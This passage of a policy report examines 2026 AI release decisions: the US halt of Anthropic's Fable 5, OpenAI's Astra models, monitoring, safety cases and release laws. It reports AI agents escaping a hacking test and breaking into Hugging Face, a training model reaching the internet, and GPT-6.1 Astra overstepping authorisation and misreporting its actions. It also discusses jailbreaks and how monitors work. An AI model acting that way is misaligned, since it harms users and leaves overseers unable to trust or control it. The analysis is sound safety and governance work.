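Most Fable 5 users lost a model they had used for only three days, and could go back to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Security teams with Mythos 5 lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, who said companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers caught up, and that the halt shortened the time they had. A ban by nationality would also have split the teams of companies with foreign engineers, even if Anthropic had been able to enforce it.

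More than 100 security and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, in a letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they also argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. These two arguments conflict, since defenders lose little if GPT-5.5 does the job as well. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Mythos 5 was deliberately less guarded and went to vetted defenders, so a way round Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take it from them. The department seems to have eventually recognized this, as it restored Mythos 5 first.

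Even American users had to wait two weeks for access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it shut out allied governments just when they needed the models for defence. If Anthropic had been able to identify users' nationality, the controls would also have left American criminals with access. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a warning about depending on models that Washington can switch off.

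### The executive order and voluntary vetting

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order on this very subject. Its text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up a review in three parts:

1. The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
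2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners.

The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A draft had asked for 90 days of government access instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

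Some officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that the order also creates, but under the order the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and has no role in approving models. The review wasn't due until 1 August. If Anthropic had waited for it and then allowed the full 30 days, Fable 5 could have come out at the end of August. CAISI had already been testing models under separate agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and more recently with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that the White House was pressing Meta to join them in late June.

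In practice the review has been less voluntary than the text suggests. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The order doesn't change the department's export powers, so the department can still force a company that declines the review to take its model offline within an afternoon. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to the testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

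The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that companies may decline. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, adds that officials did not release the document, disclose the measures or give a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the secret threshold and decides which models meet it, and that nobody is in a position to catch its errors. It also objects that there are no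 public criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. It suggests that federally funded research centres should do the assessments, since they don't depend on the developers for money.

At the end of September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed another voluntary accord. It commits the companies to embedding outside experts, but Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, doubts that self-policing is enough after a summer in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Most of the accord has yet to take effect. The deadline is 31 December for hiring external auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

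### What standard the order implied

Officials never said how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model must be taken offline. If any bypass is enough, no model qualifies for release, and Anthropic warned on the day of the order that such a rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Toner and CNAS agree that developers can't make a model fully resistant. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more serious flaw than any Amazon reported. The government left GPT-5.5 on sale, though OpenAI may have fixed the flaw since.

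Officials explained the difference by saying that only Mythos had crossed the level of ability that threatens national security. This is consistent, but it makes the jailbreak almost irrelevant. If every safeguard sometimes fails and one failure disqualifies a model this capable, the government should have kept Fable 5 from general release in the first place, and should not have allowed it back on 1 July with a fix for one jailbreak technique.

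A third reading, which fits what happened better, is that a developer must respond quickly to problems but can keep a flawed model on the market. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, believes Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. A pause of a few days would have done little harm, since officials couldn't yet tell how far the bypass went and customers had barely started using the model. A nineteen-day pause is harder to defend, because Anthropic had said on the first evening that public models could find the same flaws, and the government could have checked this quickly.

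Even a duty to pause and repair needs a severity threshold. Suppose researchers report one new bypass a month and each takes 18 days to fix. A model that goes offline for every report would be unavailable 216 days a year, about 59% of the time. If only one report in 20 is serious enough to justify a pause, downtime falls to about 3%.

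## OpenAI's Astra models, one restricted and one cancelled

The US government took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 without saying how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify this. OpenAI, by contrast, had set a limit in advance. On 7 August it wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model it was testing, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and kept the strongest hacking functions for vetted users. Less than four weeks later it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done.

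### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. Under the policy, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

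In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can do either of these things:

- Find flaws that nobody knew about in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them, of every level of severity, without human help. Specialists call such attacks zero-day exploits.
- Plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

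Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of a danger that its policy did not cover. OpenAI's policy did cover hacking, so the company had obligations as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the policy's threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

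OpenAI was already on alert because its own AI agents had got out of a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face in July, in the case where staff had to turn to an open-weight model. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened its research systems, and held back its largest training run until 28 August.

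On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The launch came only 27 days after the first warning, but the company had been strengthening its filters since February, when it released its first model rated High in cybersecurity.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The last two rows of the table come from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

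| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in a browser component (ExploitBench) | 78.5% | 100% |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

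The perfect ExploitBench score overstates Astra's skill, because its training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different old flaw that it recalled in the same software. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

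The strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from two long experiments on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. In the first experiment, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser and run commands on the underlying computer. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

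Irregular's results are less alarming. In its tests, Astra produced attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have given the model less time or computing power than OpenAI did. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published evidence shows success against only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold cautiously, which is reasonable when underestimating the model could put a dangerous tool on sale.

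### What general users could do at launch

OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the general version would help with defensive work such as checking code for security problems. It would refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, the minimal working attacks testers use to show a flaw is real.

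OpenAI measured how often the general version and the vetted version, called Daybreak Blue, completed two kinds of professional work:

| Work | Sol, general | Sol, vetted | Astra, general | Astra, vetted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For this work, vetting matters far more than the choice of model. A vetted tester who moves from Sol to Astra gains about 11 points on simulated attacks, while one who loses vetted status loses about 70. For an unvetted user, Astra is slightly worse than Sol at both tasks. In terms of the earlier model, safeguards removed about 97% of the value of exploit writing, so OpenAI in effect withheld that ability from the public and released the rest.

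The loss falls partly on people who fix software. For overloaded open-source maintainers, a working proof of concept is often the quickest way to tell a serious flaw from a false alarm. A volunteer without vetted access can ask Astra to read the code and suggest a patch, but can rarely get it to prove that the flaw can be exploited.

OpenAI warned that the launch safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". They could interrupt work that has no obvious link to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review an action and let the agent continue. For developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops.

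OpenAI had better evidence that Astra's safeguards would resist attack than it had for earlier models. Without its outer filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat earlier models, although half of them came from an automated attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and it added defences against them.

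OpenAI rated Astra High in biology, where outside testers measured both sides of the trade-off. On SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, Astra refused 82.9% of the dangerous prompts, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

### Who gets the stronger version

OpenAI's vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is older than Astra. In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). People can apply to join, including independent researchers, whereas Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing.

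Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity and request access. Members must also turn on extra account security, or they get only the standard version. This is sensible because a criminal who stole a vetted account would get nearly everything the vetting was meant to protect. OpenAI limits access for organisations and countries it considers high-risk.

OpenAI moved more slowly with Astra. It gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue. Even vetted users face limits. Daybreak Blue completed all the test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws, but Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of which fall outside the defensive work the programme covers.

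Users can lose access as well as gain it. OpenAI's systems look for patterns across an account's activity, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, and send suspicious accounts for automated and sometimes human review. The company may then:

- monitor the account more closely
- switch it to a stricter version that refuses most dual-use requests
- invite the user to apply for vetted access
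- cut off the advanced biology or cybersecurity functions
- suspend or ban the account

A business that builds a product on Astra can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive customer without cutting off the rest.

A professional tester without vetted access who spends a week looking for flaws in a client's network may trigger the same review as a criminal, and could end up with less access than an ordinary user. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". The people most likely to be shut out are freelancers and volunteers whom the phased expansion has not reached, people in restricted countries, and testers whose legitimate work goes further than Daybreak Blue allows. The completion rates measure how much each of them loses, but not how many people are affected.

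Vetting also solves only part of the original problem, because an identity check shows who a user is but not whether they have permission to attack a particular system. Misuse is riskier for verified users, since OpenAI knows whom to report, but they can still attack someone else's network. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring vetted accounts and includes stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope in its list of threats.

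### GPT-6.1 Astra and the agent that went too far

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but on 28 September it said that it would not. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also criticised how the model reported its work to the user. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model also showed more deception than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

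According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the same model was better at finishing difficult work, an improvement on what OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it also continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

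A filter on requests can't help here, because there is nothing wrong with the request. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to update some customer records, but the agent lacks permission to open the database. It finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and logs in with that. A classifier that blocked the manager's request would have to block most office work. Vetting the manager would not help either, since the manager is honest and may be the one harmed.

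The two qualities conflict because both concern what an agent does when it meets an obstacle. It can stop, ask the user, look for a permitted alternative, or bypass the obstacle. If trainers reward finished tasks without noticing how the agent finished them, they reward bypassing the obstacle as much as finding a permitted alternative. If they punish overstepping heavily, the agent may learn to give up at the first error message.

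OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how strong the temptation can be. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and planted an extra prize in surrounding systems that the agents were not supposed to attack. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously tried to get the extra prize in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, but it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs. On tasks this hard, a well-behaved agent nearly always fails, and a customer who saw only the results might think it lazy.

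In easier office settings, Sol tried to get past a warning or an access restriction 64% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 19% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had therefore improved a great deal, though it still showed the behaviour, and GPT-6.1 Astra was a step back from it.

How much overstepping is acceptable depends on how bad the worst cases are. Suppose a cautious agent abandons 100 of every 1,000 tasks and oversteps on 5, while a persistent one abandons 40 and oversteps on 15. If an abandoned task counts as 1 unit of harm, the persistent agent avoids 60 units but adds 10 oversteps, so it is better if the average overstep does less than 6 units of harm. Most oversteps are probably trivial, such as opening a file without asking. But if one in 1,000 is a break-in that does 10,000 units of harm, break-ins alone add 10 units to the average, and the cautious agent is better.

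Inaccurate reporting makes each overstep more harmful. Users can often limit the damage if they learn that an agent has sent an unauthorised email or changed a setting, but they won't look for damage if they read that everything went as planned.

Making the agent ask before it does anything consequential is a partial remedy. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave it written rules about when to ask, the rate fell to 8.0%. The rules made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, 3.0% against 3.4%, because training had already removed most of the problem. Such rules help most with a model that oversteps often, but they work only if the model follows them. The requests also take up the user's attention, and someone who approves fifty a day may stop reading them.

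### What the cancellation cost

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra sacrificed much less benefit than withholding Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so customers lost only the improvement between the two versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so they waited at most about two months longer for a newer model. In the formal model, B was small because it covered only the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and a moderate added risk was enough to outweigh it.

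OpenAI did not discard the work either. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would keep the same base model, look for the cause of the deception, and retrain with rewards for the right behaviour. This makes it more plausible that a safety team could win the argument. For the same reason, the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor were ahead and OpenAI had no good older model to sell.

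Press accounts of the decision rely on Jain's interview and give no test scores, so outsiders can't tell what standard OpenAI had set or how far short of it the model fell. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted more than a cancelled launch and had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He also challenged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to support the request, since Altman had called for slower development.

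Uthmeier had a point about training, because a model can misbehave inside the company before release, as an early version of Mythos Preview did. On 20 September, eight days before OpenAI announced the cancellation, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

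### Several layers of protection

OpenAI combines alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, with monitoring to catch it when it doesn't and security measures that limit what it can reach. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI explains that it relies most on isolation during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. When staff or customers use a model, it needs access to the internet and their files, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls around the model. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

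Several imperfect layers of safeguards can add up to strong protection, but only if they fail in different cases. If each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous actions and the misses are unrelated, one action in 1,000 gets through. If an action that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, 25 in 1,000 get through. OpenAI tries to make its layers fail in different cases, so in biology it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

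Monitoring is expensive and can be slow. OpenAI estimated in August that its internal system added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watched. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false, and were expected to stop the work if they couldn't. That hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to adapt its browser attack, but an agent can delete a company's files in seconds. By November, OpenAI could halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of the remaining delay is in detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

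The monitor for customers' agents can pause a task automatically, but OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss some misbehaviour or act too late to prevent harm. It reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and in *Safety overview* (2026) OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less revealing than Sol's. That is a reason not to release a model with known conduct problems and rely on the monitor to catch them. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that such safeguards cannot replace good alignment.

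### Safety cases

By November, OpenAI was also using safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

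Under a capability threshold, the developer can go ahead if testers look for a dangerous ability and don't find it. A safety case instead requires the developer to give positive reasons to believe that the system is safe, so a gap in the evidence counts against release. OpenAI's decision in August followed similar logic, because the company acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, before confirming that the level had been reached.

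A simplified case for an agent might look like this:

1. **Claim:** customers can use the agent for office work without serious unauthorised actions.
2. **Argument:** the agent rarely oversteps, the monitor stops most of the serious attempts, and the agent's permissions limit the damage from the rest.
3. **Evidence:** test results for each of these three statements.
4. **Limits:** the kinds of work and levels of access that the tests covered, outside which the case does not apply.

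GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed on the first part of the argument. The decision is harder when the tests find nothing wrong. If an agent never oversteps in 1,000 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, it could overstep up to about 3,000 times a day. More tests narrow the range, but only for work that resembles the tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's system card six days after the launch to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

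OpenAI both writes these arguments and decides whether they are good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report for GPT-6 Astra but kept the full version private, partly because the details could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore check the published test results but not the whole argument that OpenAI's leaders accepted.

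## What company policies and laws require before release

OpenAI wrote the rules for releasing GPT-6 Astra and decided itself that the model met them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also judge their models against their own policies. California and the European Union now require such policies by law, and New York is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Of these laws, only the EU's lets a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market because it is too dangerous.

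### The three company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has been at version 3.1 since April 2026.

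| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra safeguards | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| What counts as enough | A strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that an internal body accepts |
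| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| Whether lost legitimate use counts | Only within a judgement about the whole company | In choosing among safeguards | In general terms |

Whether a model gives "significant" help depends on the comparison. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For its higher biology threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates help companies notice a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. But a model can then trigger a filter even when every rival already offers the same ability, and the filter hinders biologists while preventing little harm.

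None of the companies has published a number for how much remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards it would then need. It adds that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. OpenAI lists three claims a developer can rely on: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that it's unclear how much assurance would be enough.

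OpenAI's rule for Critical models looks stricter because the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra did so first. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, in a single post, it set out the safeguards a Critical model needs and declared Astra's sufficient. It had paused some of the work in between, so the rule had an effect, but outsiders had no chance to examine the standard before OpenAI applied it.

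Anthropic once had a similar rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with separate plans for Anthropic itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views and not Anthropic's, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that the company could always revise its policy. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It did so in November, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it no longer promises.

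Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic requires an outside review only in limited cases, such as when the trust asks for one or when the company heavily redacts a report on a model that can automate AI research.

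Google DeepMind's process is similar. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, its Frontier Safety Framework bars any broad release until a designated internal body has approved a documented safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) also promises to decide explicitly whether risks are acceptable. The assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the latest version an improvement, but finds that its governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

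### How the companies count lost legitimate use

Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about benefits. It commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cited was that Anthropic would stay in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI and making safety practices practical for other developers.

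That is a judgement about whether Anthropic should exist as a leading AI company. It would be much the same whether a filter blocked a hundred biologists or a hundred thousand. Under the policy's plan for the higher biology threshold, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to "an expanded set of potential use cases", which would also tend to make filters less precise. The protections include exemptions for trusted users, which are the main relief for specialists.

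Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should try to recommend safeguards that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group therefore has reason to prefer safeguards that block fewer legitimate uses, but preserving those uses can't justify releasing a model whose safeguards fall short. The group also doesn't have to determine whether a safeguard does more harm than it prevents.

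When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in 2024, it said it aimed to weigh the overall benefits of its models against their risks and to balance safety with access and innovation, but it gave no method for doing so.

### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

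The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but would not reach "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework.

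SB 53 also addresses marginal risk by letting developers disregard information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can't argue under this law that its model is harmless because a competitor's model would give the same answer.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring the published framework, but the law gives nobody the power to block a release. It makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, which is useful because companies have weakened some of them. However, the company still chooses what to promise and can change its framework if it publishes its reasons. This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate than precise ones.

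METR (2025) published a template for such a framework, drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice and partly from SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company could probably meet much of the paperwork requirement with a document like that.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if it was amended to drop the prohibition and bring it close to California's law. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained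 a similar prohibition.

### The EU's power to stop a release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Most of them do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has refused to. Signatories must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

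The Code then goes further than the state laws. Before release, a signatory must:

1. Define tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what the model can do.
2. Say in advance which tiers are acceptable and why, leaving room for error in the tests.
3. Compare the model, with its safeguards, against those criteria.
4. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again.

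OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. The top hacking tier repeats the Critical threshold that Astra later met. OpenAI also commits to recording why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Recording these conditions is valuable because safeguards that were adequate when OpenAI accepted the risk may fail against a jailbreak found later. For manipulation, OpenAI has no settled tiers and relies mostly on monitoring after release.

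The company still writes its own criteria, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, demand further safeguards, restrict sales or order a withdrawal. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act grants equivalent powers.

| | Duty to publish | Release standard | Power to stop a release |
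|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Framework, and a report with each new model | The developer's own framework | None |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar | The developer's own framework | None in the final text's release rules |
| EU AI Act and Code (enforceable since August 2026) | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk; fuller reports go to the Commission | The developer's own criteria, which the Commission can challenge | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

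Neither the state laws nor the Code requires a developer to consider the legitimate uses a safeguard blocks. EU institutions must act proportionately, so a company challenging a Commission order in court could raise the loss of those uses. The EU's ban on nudification tools could be strict partly because few people lose anything from it.

### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal law that sets a safety standard for releasing a general-purpose model. The government took Fable 5 offline in June using export controls, which regulate who may receive a technology but do not set safety requirements for it.

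In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have displaced some state laws, but after criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

The bill's requirement that a danger be "imminent" is hard to meet for the danger that worries biologists most. Someone who gets a model's help with a pathogen may need a year of laboratory work to use that help, so a court might find no imminent danger on the day of release even if the model was very likely to cause an epidemic eventually. The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that its model is safe. But a court hearing has advantages over the June directive, because the government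 would have to disclose its evidence and a judge could reject it.

The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September is voluntary, so it does not require companies to publish or give anyone the power to stop anything. OpenAI's own proposals include industry-led standards and compatible international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop". If governments adopted such rules, they could set a common limit to replace each company's private one.

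### Products that cannot be made fully safe

Courts have long had to judge products that are both useful and dangerous, and in much of the United States they use the risk-utility test. The version in the 1998 *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Judges and juries look at how useful the product is, how likely and serious the injuries are, and whether the maker could have removed the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive. In some California cases, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

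Suppose a guard for a power saw costs $10 and would prevent $25 worth of injuries per saw. Under the risk-utility test, a saw without the guard is probably defective. Now suppose the guard also prevents some cuts that buyers value at $20. The guard's total cost is then $30, more than the injuries it prevents, so the unguarded saw passes the test. This is the same comparison as the earlier model's test for adding safeguards. Of all the tests here, the risk-utility test deals most directly with filters that also block legitimate uses.

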